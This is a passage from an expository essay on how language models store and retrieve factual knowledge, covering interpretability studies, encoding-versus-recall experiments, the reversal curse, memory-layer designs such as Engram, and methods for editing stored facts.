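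They now had a functioning memory taken from a trained language model and knew its input, output and every weight, but they still couldn't work out how it turned names into sports. One hypothesis was that individual neurons detect particular combinations of first name and surname and directly promote the right sport. Each neuron would serve many athletes, and the errors would cancel out across neurons. Experiments contradicted simple versions of this idea. Another hypothesis was that the first layers work somewhat like a hash table, giving names that share a word very different internal codes, which later layers map to sports. The team found some evidence for this, but it didn't explain how the later layers do the mapping. They considered the ambitious version of the project a failure.

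The difficulty was partly practical, because the computation was spread over many neurons in several layers, and each neuron helped recall many athletes. But Nanda and colleagues also argued that even a perfect analysis might find nothing more to explain. If an intermediate step represented something meaningful that helped determine the sport, such as the country a name comes from, the network could use that step to make better guesses about athletes it had never encountered, so it would be generalising. In pure memorisation, the only meaningful properties are which athlete the name refers to, which describes the input, and which sport that athlete plays, which describes the output. An interpretable step in between would have nothing to represent, so "lookup table" may be the best available description of the computation.

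The argument explains why facts are harder to analyse than grammar or arithmetic, where intermediate results have their own meaning. It also fits the earlier contrast between a phone book, which is only a list of entries, and the office extensions, which follow a rule that someone could discover in the network.

However, a procedure can be intelligible even if its intermediate results aren't meaningful. A slot number in a hash table doesn't describe the person whose name produced it, but we can explain what the number is for and predict when two names will collide. Similarly, the keys in a matrix memory may be arbitrary patterns, but we can still explain recall with dot products and calculate the interference. A description of this kind for the athletes would be shorter than the list of athletes and would explain more than the word "table". The team didn't find one, but that doesn't show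 that none exists.

A network might also store arbitrary pairs by exploiting coincidences. In base64, a way of writing data as text, "VA==" stands for "T". Someone could remember this by noticing that "VA" and "T" together spell VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. The link doesn't help with new codes, but it is easy to understand. If networks use similar shortcuts, memorisation could have interpretable steps, though researchers might have to find a different shortcut for each item.

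### What "lookup table" explains

The athlete study seems, at first, to support explanation at the computational level. The researchers had complete access to the mechanism, but the best description they could offer was a list of inputs and outputs. The computational level also explains why they found no rule, which no examination of neurons could do. An athlete's name doesn't determine the sport, so a network that answers correctly has to store something for each athlete.

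But we can't tell from the list why the small network was wrong 14% of the time, which other athletes an edit would affect, or how many more names the network could hold. The sorted list, the hash table and the trained network in the phone book example are all lookup tables in this sense, yet they differ on these points. Calling the network a lookup table therefore mostly restates its function without specifying an algorithm. When the pairs are arbitrary, a computational-level account can explain why the model must store them, and perhaps predict that it will do better with athletes who appear often in the training text. To explain its errors and the effects of changing it, we also need to know how the pairs are stored.

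The description is still useful to someone studying a larger system. If an analyst knows that certain layers take a name and produce a representation of a sport, they can treat those layers as a single component and explain how the rest of the model uses it. Their explanation of the whole model would be mechanistic, although they would understand that component only by its function.

Jack Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic produced explanations of this sort in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that approximates their outputs using a few active features at a time. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing how the active features influence one another and the answer. When the model added 36 and 59, for example, some features estimated the sum, while another responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending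 in 9 and promoted answers ending in 5. That feature is an entry in a small addition table, and its purpose is clear because the graph shows how the model combines it with the estimate.

They also examined a question about Michael Jordan's sport. Features for a familiar person promoted the answer and inhibited the model's default tendency to decline the question. When asked about the invented name Michael Batkin, the model answered that it didn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, it answered that Batkin played chess. Those features strongly affected whether the model named a sport, but they evidently didn't store Batkin's sport, since he has none. Salehjahromi and colleagues' caution applies to cases like this.

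Attribution graphs are limited evidence about storage. Lindsey and co-authors said their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graphs don't explain why a head attended to the subject. The substitute network has a separate feature for Michael Jordan because the researchers trained it to use few features at a time, and the original weights may have no corresponding part.

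### Taking the weights apart

In early 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and co-authors introduced another approach, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes a network's original weights as a sum of components. Each component can spread over every layer and should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few components as possible for any particular input.

The last condition helps with the earlier matrix memory, whose four weights fitted two sets of items, one with the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) and the other with (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the inputs that occur are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the first decomposition needs only one component to handle each input, while the second needs both. Knowing which inputs occur can therefore help identify the separate items when the weights alone do not determine them.

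The method recovered the intended components in several toy networks, including one that passed five inputs through two hidden units. A second version later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition, was easier to train and worked on somewhat larger examples. If such methods succeed on the facts in a language model, they could identify a separate contribution for the Eiffel Tower's city, even though that fact shares every weight with other facts and has no region of the network to itself. However, the toy networks had known, distinct mechanisms, and a language model might not divide so cleanly.

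Jack Merullo and co-authors tried a coarser decomposition on full language models in 2025. They separated directions in the weights by how sharply changes along them affected the model's average error over many texts. A direction that matters for only a few texts has little effect on this average. Removing such directions greatly reduced the models' ability to recite passages from their training data, but largely preserved their logical reasoning. The models also got worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions without a supporting text. Recall of facts therefore seems to depend partly on directions that the model rarely needs, though the method separates only broad kinds of ability and can't isolate individual facts.

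## Can a model store a fact and still fail to reach it?

When a language model names the wrong sport for an athlete, it may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it but failed to retrieve it for this question. In the unlearning experiments, retraining on some facts brought back others, which suggested that models can fail to retrieve facts they still store. Psychologists in the 1960s faced the same ambiguity when they tried to explain why people forget words they have just heard.

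### Available and accessible memories

In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called a memory available if it is still in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. In their experiment, 929 high-school students each heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once, with a category name before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". All the students then wrote down the words they remembered, but only half had the category names printed on their sheets.

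For a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students recalled about 16 words without the category names and about 35 with them, a rise of 126%. Both groups had the same experience until the test began, so on average they must have stored the same words. Guessing explains very little of the difference. On one list, students with the category names wrote down 3.1 more words each. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guesses would have added only 0.16 correct words, but the actual difference in correct words was 1.7.

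On lists with several words per category, the category names helped students recall words from more categories. But students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category from which they recalled any, with or without the names. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that reaching a group of memories and reaching the items within it are separate processes.

They also warned against inferring what is available from what is accessible. Repeating the same test can change the result. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people tried to recall a list three times in succession, and only about half the words appeared in all three attempts. A recognition test, which shows people a word and asks whether they learned it, can also miss words they have stored. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 word pairs until they had recalled them perfectly twice.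 They then failed to recognise about 10% of the words they had just been able to recall.

### What "stored" could mean in a network

In one respect, this kind of experiment is easier to run on a language model. Prompts don't change the weights, so researchers don't need two groups with matching experience. If a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another that gives no hint of the answer, the information needed to answer was in its weights both times.

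It is harder to establish what is available. Anyone can list the contents of a phone book by reading every line, but a network has no list of entries to read, and in a matrix memory, different sets of stored pairs can produce the same weights. Researchers therefore have to choose a test of access and count a fact as stored if the model passes.

A useful test of whether a model has stored a fact has to use cues that don't supply the answer, but it can't require every reasonable question to produce the fact. If any cue were allowed, almost anything would count as stored. The matrix from the earlier example, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), returns (3, 7) when cued with (3, 6.5), although nobody stored (3, 7). For any pair of numbers, some cue will make this matrix return it. A language model will similarly repeat almost anything a prompt tells it to repeat. Requiring every reasonable question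 to produce the fact would be too strict, because then no stored fact could be inaccessible by definition.

### Empty shelves or lost keys

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a test that requires only prompting, so it works even on models whose weights are secret. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text. For example, one article says that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The researchers gave each model the article's text up to the answer, here Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In another version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model succeeded at either task.

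To count as known, a fact had to pass a stricter test without the article. Two direct questions asked for the bassist and two reverse questions asked for the band, each in a formal and a conversational wording. The model answered every question eight times. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

and the model passes if the grade exceeds 0.5. A model therefore encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, and knows it if it passes all four questions.

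The models also answered the questions after "thinking", which means generating intermediate text first. Calderon and colleagues sorted the facts into five profiles. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes the fact nor answers correctly. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but doesn't answer correctly even with thinking. Two more profiles cover encoded facts that the model recalls directly and those it recalls only with thinking. In the fifth, the model fails the encoding tasks but answers correctly with thinking, perhaps by working out the fact from other facts.

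The study covered 13 models from OpenAI and Google. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% (the paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%), and even with thinking they failed on 11% to 12%. These models are from 2025, so their successors may do better. Among Google's open Gemma3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

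Recall was worst for rare facts and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points, but the gap in recall was over 21 points. The table covers only encoded facts.

| Model and type of fact or question | Recalled without thinking | Gain from thinking |
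|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 20.1 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | 19 points |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 12 points |

Part of the gap between encoding and recall could come from how the two are defined. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question about a rare fact, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time. If the chance is 95% for popular facts, the figures are nearly 100% and 81%. Rare facts would seem almost as well encoded as popular ones but much harder to recall, even though the encoding tasks and the questions were equally difficult for any given fact.

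This calculation exaggerates the effect, because results for questions about the same fact are not independent and grading eight answers removes some of the randomness. It also doesn't apply to the comparison of directions, because each direction has two questions. Still, the figure of 26% to 34% measures both the difference between storage and access and the difference between a lenient test and a strict one.

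The encoding test can also mistake a guess for a stored fact, because an article of about 100 words gives a capable model a lot to guess from. Calderon and colleagues filtered out facts that seemed guessable, and the smallest Gemma3 model often failed the test, which shows that the context doesn't simply give the answers away. A larger model may still be better at guessing.

### Why thinking helps

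These questions each asked for a single fact, whereas thinking is usually associated with problems that take several steps. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the improvement. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a fact it has encoded.

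Models trained to think became more consistently correct, whereas more varied answers would have made them less likely to get the same question right every time. With thinking, these models also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence for retrieval. It is weaker evidence against inference, as they partly acknowledge, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

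The result was different for the Gemma3 models, which had no special training in thinking. When asked to reason step by step, they became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight tries, but less likely to give it consistently. The benefit of thinking may therefore depend on how developers train a model to do it.

According to Calderon and colleagues, another 2026 study found two ways thinking can help recall. The extra tokens give the model more computation, and the related facts it writes down act as cues, roughly as the printed category names did for the students.

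### Knowledge that the output doesn't show

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in a model's activations. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a scoring method S, which assigns a number to each possible answer,

K = pairs with S(right answer) > S(wrong answer) / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right, and four answers, including "BMW", were wrong, so there were eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. BMW was a tempting mistake because it makes an engine called the B58. When Gekhman and colleagues scored each answer by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would generate it, the right answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability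 of "True" as the score, the right answer scored higher in five. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations for a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. This limits how much a user can gain by generating many answers and picking the best. Choosing with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised accuracy further, to 32.0%.

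Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. However, the probe's input includes the proposed answer, so the probe only has to recognise a correct answer, not retrieve it. The activations at "Volvo Buses" may contain information that the model could not have reached from the question alone, and later layers may not use that information.

They define knowledge as hidden only if an internal score does better than every possible score based on the model's outputs, but they tested just three output-based scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the model would produce some apparently hidden facts if the prompt resembled the original text, so those facts would be accessible in a way the three scores missed. The two studies used different models and questions, so this remains a hypothesis. Still, under this definition, a fact can stop being "hidden" because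 someone finds a better prompt, without any change to the model.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". In 30 of the facts the name always came before the description, and in another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. They then gave the model one half of a fact in a new wording and asked for the other half.

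| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description that had always followed its name in training, the model assigned the correct name about the same probability as a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. But models could easily reverse the original statement when it was in the prompt.

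The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) stores the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value (0, 1), but it can't recall the key from the value in its normal operation. Multiplying the matrix by the value gives (0, 0.8), which is not the key. If we swap the matrix's rows and columns first, the same multiplication gives exactly (0.6, 0.8). The four weights therefore contain the information needed for reverse recall, but retrieving it takes an operation that the memory doesn't normally perform. Similarly, a transformer has no general way to run a feed-forward layer backwards while it processes a prompt.

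Berglund and colleagues suggest a related explanation. Training on "A is B" may change the representation of A to include information about B. That training step doesn't involve predicting A from B, so it doesn't reward the model for adding information about A to the representation of B.

In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. Later work showed that this gap depends on training. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama, which has a different training objective, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained models on reversed text that kept names intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks.

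Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is now much smaller in practice. GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions was 9 points without thinking and 2 with it. But its training text may have stated many of these facts in both orders, so the results don't show that GPT-5 can learn a fact in one order and recall it in the other. Testing that would require invented facts.

Most of the models also did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from four possible answers. They could do this without a stored link from the bassist to the band. A model given "Love and Money" as an option can retrieve the band's bassist in the usual direction and check whether he matches the question. The result therefore doesn't establish what Calderon and colleagues infer from it, that models store the link in both directions and merely have trouble recalling one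 of them. Thinking might also work without the reverse link if the model lists candidate bands and checks each one.

### Text that has to start at the beginning

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that models such as GPT-2 could reproduce memorised text in sequence but had trouble reaching a particular part of it directly, much as people often have to run through a memorised poem from the start to find one line. Permuting the content helped, and so did having the model recite the relevant text before answering.

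Recitation turns parametric memory into context memory. Attention can then reach any part of the recited passage, and the model can also reverse the statements in it. This may be another reason why thinking helps with reverse questions. GPT-2 is old and small, but newer models seem to have a milder form of the same difficulty. Models from 2025 still did better on Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, which lets a model continue a passage in sequence, than on their questions, which require it to reach one fact directly.

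In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies to separate storing a fact from extracting it. If each biography appeared in only one form, a model could memorise it word for word and still be unable to answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. Models could extract the facts if the training text also contained paraphrases or gave the sentences in different orders. Probes showed that this variety led models to store a person's details in the activations at the person's name, whereas without it the details depended more on the surrounding words.

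These models could recite the facts but not answer questions about them, and later practice didn't fix that. Extraction therefore depended on how training had stored the facts in the weights. This could also help explain Calderon and colleagues' result for rare facts, since a rare fact probably appears in fewer wordings. As Berglund and colleagues report, Allen-Zhu and Li's models still couldn't recall facts in reverse, even with varied training text.

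### Facts that arrive too late

A model may be able to retrieve two facts separately but not one after the other. In 2024, Eden Biran and co-authors studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can retrieve his spouse's name. They found that models usually identified the person in early layers and the final answer in later ones. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the computation may already have passed the layers that could retrieve his spouse's name.

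To test this, Biran and co-authors copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use them. At least one such copy produced the right answer in up to 66% of the cases a model had got wrong. This is a lenient measure, because only one of the many pairs of layers they tried had to work. The result still shows that the weights often contained both facts, and that the order of the layers could prevent the model from combining them.

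A transformer processes each token through its layers once, so where it stores a fact affects which chains of facts it can follow. A phone book doesn't have this limitation, because a caller can use the result of one lookup to make another. If a model writes down "John Lennon" before continuing, it can process the name from the first layer again, so the limitation matters most when the model has to answer immediately.

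### Links that form a map

The form of storage can also make a chain of facts easier to follow. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The models learned every link between neighbouring points. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to name the first point after the centre when given the last point. On the remaining paths, whose links they had seen only one at a time, the models named the first point with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs with up to 50,000 points.

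If the model stored the links as a lookup table, it would have to start at the end of a path and look up one preceding point after another, up to ten times. Training gave no feedback on these intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that such a long chain of lookups should be extremely hard to learn, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with the path's length.

They found that training had instead given points on the same path similar vectors. Let Φ(u) be the vector for point u. In simplified form, the two kinds of memory calculate how strongly u suggests v as

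lookup: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)  
geometry: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In the lookup, the vectors are arbitrary and W contains the links, whereas in the geometry, the vectors themselves show which points are close. Suppose every point on one path has a vector near (1, 0) and every point on another has one near (0, 1). The last point on the first path then has a dot product of about 1 with the first point on that path and about 0 with the first point on the other, so a single comparison is enough to choose the right path. The model failed at the task when its vectors were kept fixed during training.

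The geometry also appeared when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models only on the links, so the need to find paths doesn't explain it. Ease of learning doesn't explain it either, because in small networks of points a lookup table could form in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. In a simpler model, they trace the geometry to the way training favours certain patterns in the links, but they don't have a full explanation for transformers.

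The geometry makes individual links less precise and could make unrelated items appear linked. It also doesn't remove the reversal curse, since the large experiments worked best when the training data included every link in both directions. So far, evidence for this kind of reasoning comes only from artificial tasks, and we don't know how much of a language model's factual memory has a similar form.

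### A separate access step, or a function that depends on storage?

Some of these results support the idea that retrieval is a separate operation that can fail while storage remains intact. Thinking and copying activations to an earlier layer both leave a model's weights unchanged, yet each can recover answers that the model would otherwise miss, much as category names helped the students.

The reversal curse fits this idea less well. Berglund and colleagues' models could complete the invented facts in their original order, so a behavioural test would count the facts as encoded and the reverse failures as recall failures. But "lost keys" implies that the keys once existed, and a memory that links names to descriptions may have no key for finding a name from a description. Training on reversed text adds links from descriptions to names, which changes what the model stores. Recall failures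 therefore include both facts that need a better cue and facts that need another association, and a model's answers alone aren't always enough to distinguish them.

We can specify the function of a memory without describing its mechanism. Calderon and colleagues specified which cues work for models whose weights they couldn't inspect. We can always include such limits in the function, for example by saying that a model can name a band's bassist when given the band, but can't name the band when given the bassist.

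The function's limits are harder to explain. The computational level accounts for some of them. Anderson and Schooler argued that a memory suited to its environment should favour facts that people often need, so we would expect rare facts to be harder to recall. But the same approach makes the wrong prediction for reversal. Berglund and colleagues point out that texts often state the same fact in both orders, so an ideal predictor that had learned "A is B" should also assign a higher probability to "B is A". GPT-3 didn't, and explaining this requires looking at what each training step changes in the weights.

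For the memorised paths, a lookup table and a geometry could give the same answer to every question about which points are neighbours. If we define the function only as returning neighbours, we can describe it without saying which of the two the model uses. But the form of storage affects how easily the model can learn to find a whole path.

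## Does giving a model a separate memory make the two kinds of explanation match?

In an ordinary transformer, researchers need experiments to find out whether any step retrieves a fact. Some models have such a step by design, with code that takes a cue, selects a few stored vectors and returns them. In these models, "it retrieves" could describe both what the model does and a part that people can inspect and change, but only if the model relies on that part for its answers and the part contains what people think it contains.

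*Neural Turing Machines* (2014) introduced reading and writing operations that a network can learn to use. The design connects a network, called the controller, to a table of memory. The controller gives every row a weight and reads the weighted average, whereas a computer program reads a single row. If two rows contain 10 and 20 and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the controller reads 11. It also writes to each row in proportion to a weight. The operations are trainable because a small change in the weights changes the result only slightly, so training can adjust them gradually. When nearly all the weight is on a few rows, stored items stay largely separate. This is roughly the addressable memory that Gallistel and King had called for.

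### A few slots among millions

The controller fills its table while it works on a task. A memory layer, by contrast, has a table of keys and values that training sets, like a model's other weights. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced some of a transformer's feed-forward layers with lookups in a table of about a million such pairs, or slots:

1. The layer turns a token's vector into a query.
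2. It finds the keys with the largest dot products with the query, for example the best 32.
3. A softmax turns these 32 scores into weights.
4. The layer adds up the 32 values in proportion to their weights, and in the improved version it also rescales the sum according to the token's own vector.

A memory layer closely resembles the description of an ordinary feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. But hundreds of entries can contribute to an ordinary layer's output at once, while only a few slots in a memory layer contribute at all. A researcher can therefore list exactly which slots the model read for a given token.

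Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) avoids this by building every key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combinations. The layer also splits the query in two, scores the 2,048 half-keys, keeps the best 32 from each list and searches only the 1,024 combinations of those. This always finds the best 32 keys, because a key's score is the sum of its two half-scores. If a half-key isn't among the best 32 in its list, each of those 32 would form a higher-scoring key with the same partner, so no key containing it can be in the top 32.

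The table adds many weights but very little computation. When Berges and colleagues added one to a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy on the Natural Questions test rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. A mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each token, scored only 8.1% with slightly more parameters and about the same computation. With a table of 64 million slots, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 62.1 on TriviaQA, another test of factual questions. This was close to the 64.0 scored by a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times the computation.

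However, replacing just three feed-forward layers with memory layers that shared one table worked best. With six memory layers, the model predicted its training text no better than with one, so the feed-forward layers must do something that the table can't.

We know how a memory layer chooses its slots, but not what the slots mean. Training sets the half-keys, and each one forms part of 1,024 keys, so it can't be tailored to a single item. *MoME* (2026) used 670 pairs of prompts to test what determines the choice of slot in a related design. In most of the places where the model chose between slots, it chose similarly when a word kept its sense and differently when the sense changed. This makes some slots easier to interpret, but in terms of word senses rather than facts about the world.

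### A table of phrases

DeepSeek's Engram replaces learned keys with addresses that people can read. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works at each position in a text:

1. Engram treats variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", as the same.
2. It takes the phrase formed by the last two tokens and the phrase formed by the last three.
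3. Eight hash functions turn each phrase into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables, so the two phrases retrieve 16 vectors in total.
4. Engram joins these vectors and compares the result with the token's current vector in the model. The comparison gives a number between 0 and 1, called the gate.
5. It multiplies the retrieved content by the gate and adds it to the residual stream.

This is like the phone book's hash table, except that Engram doesn't store the phrases themselves. It therefore can't check whether it has found the right entry, and two phrases with the same row number share a row. Two phrases are unlikely to share all eight rows, and the gate can shrink content that doesn't fit the context. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them. With a table of 100 billion parameters stored outside the graphics processor,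 the model ran at most 2.8% slower.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same text. Each had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active for each token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. In the other, they replaced some of the experts with Engram, which had 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
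| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Engram's gains were smallest on the first two tests, where we would expect a simple store of facts to help most. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that Engram saves the other layers work. Earlier research had found that a language model needs about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to Diana, not to a country or a title. A lookup can supply much of this at once. In the model with Engram, the representations in layer 5 were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the other model, which leaves more layers for reasoning. The model with Engram was also better at finding several items hidden in a long text, scoring 97.0 against 84.2 even when the two models were equally good at predicting text. Cheng and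 colleagues think this is because attention no longer has to deal with short phrases.

Cheng and colleagues then switched Engram off in the trained model. The model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. The model clearly depends on Engram for facts, but, as with causal tracing, Engram might only help it recognise the subject while other layers supply the fact. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the model never trained without Engram, so switching it off may itself disrupt the model.

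Engram looks up vectors using at most three consecutive tokens, which limits what its table can do by itself. If each word is one token, the table could store something about Lima under "capital of Peru". But in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", no three consecutive tokens include both "Eiffel" and "city". Engram looks up the same vectors at "Tower" whether the question is about the tower's city or its height. The table may retrieve information about the tower, but other parts of the model have to combine that information with the question to produce "Paris".

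A model can also have such a memory and barely use it. *Think Twice* (2026) reports on two models with tables of this kind, the larger containing 1.77 billion parameters. After training, the gate averaged at most 0.0141, and the memory changed the residual stream by less than 1%. The developers removed the tables with almost no loss in performance. The models' first layers already combined up to four neighbouring tokens, which may have made the tables redundant before the first lookup. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables. Researchers can see from a model's code that it contains a retrieval step, but they have to measure whether its answers depend on that step.

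The gate makes this easier than in an ordinary transformer because it is a single number that anyone can read. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, it opened at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great". But their model computes eight gates per token, and they displayed the ones that best tracked such phrases because not all the others had a pattern they could interpret.

### Updating only some of the slots

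Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to limit the damage that training on new facts does to old ones by changing only the slots that a new fact uses much more than other text does. They gave each slot a score:

score = (reads of this slot / all reads for the new fact) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and b is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. Suppose a slot accounts for 0.5% of the reads for the new fact and appears in 9 of the 1,000 batches. Its score is 0.005 × log(1001/10), or about 0.023. Another slot accounts for 1% of the reads but appears in 999 batches, so its score is about 0.00001. The second slot probably helps with grammar or something equally general, and the method does not change it.

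Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 TriviaQA facts to models with 1.3 billion parameters, using sparse updates that changed at most 500 slots at a time. They compared this with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with LoRA, which corrects each weight matrix by adding a limited number of outer products. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on Natural Questions, where scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after the sparse updates. Part of the advantage came from a different update rule, but sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same rule. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), researchers added memory layers to already trained models and again found little forgetting.

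A single fact still involves many slots, and those slots can also serve other facts. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that a model read both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. For the first American-born winner of golf's British Open, there were 193, and the model had to update 100 slots before it could answer. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, there were 169, but updating 25 slots was enough. The method identifies a small set of weights that can be changed to add a fact with little harm to the rest.

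An answer can depend on many slots even when their contents are readable. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a model that writes to its slots as it reads a text, so researchers can trace each slot back to a particular token. When the model had to find a six-digit number in a text of about 4,000 tokens, most of the slots it read contained the correct next digit, but some didn't. It gave the right answer by combining 16 slots.

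### Writing a fact under a phrase

Engram allows more precise changes, because anyone can calculate which rows a phrase will use. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) wrote facts about individual users, such as the name of someone's doctor, into small Engram models with up to 1.22 billion parameters, using about 16 rows per fact. For 16 test facts, the gate at the triggering phrase rose from 0.02 to 0.99, and the activations at every other position in the sentence stayed exactly the same. These facts do have specific locations, and restoring a fact's rows deletes it.

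But each place belongs to a phrase, so a fact stored under "My favorite spice is" couldn't be retrieved with "I love the spice". Li had to write it again for every wording he expected. The memory also couldn't be used to connect two facts. The model could give the name of a user's doctor, but not the doctor's workplace unless that was stored separately. When Li wrote the facts into an earlier layer's table instead, recall fell from perfect to about a quarter, because later layers altered the added content. The successful edits therefore worked mainly by pushing the model directly towards the next word. They show what people can store in such a table, and what training stores there may be quite different.

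In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a language model with a similar table of phrases. They had the model reword each fact, calculated how the retrieved content should change, and spread the change over all the phrases involved, with smaller changes to common ones. After 2,000 edits, the method succeeded on 99.5% of the original wordings and 97.0% of new ones. Training only the vectors for the original wording succeeded on 59.1% of new wordings. The score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8 to 85.2.

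The failures fit the mechanism well. About 2% of the new wordings used none of the phrases changed for that fact, but these caused half of the failures on new wordings. Over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions involved a phrase that an edit had changed. The list of changed phrases predicts both kinds of error, which a description of the function, such as "returns the updated fact", would not.

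Cai and colleagues also undid the changes for one fact at a time. The model usually lost the new answer, whereas undoing other changes at random had no effect. This is good evidence about where the new fact is stored but, as with edits to ordinary weights, it doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the same place.

### Documents outside the model

Keeping the facts in ordinary text removes this uncertainty. Retrieval-augmented generation takes this approach, using a search program to add relevant documents to the prompt. Anyone can read a record, correct it and confirm that the other records haven't changed. For the store itself, the functional description matches the mechanism almost as well as it does for a printed phone book.

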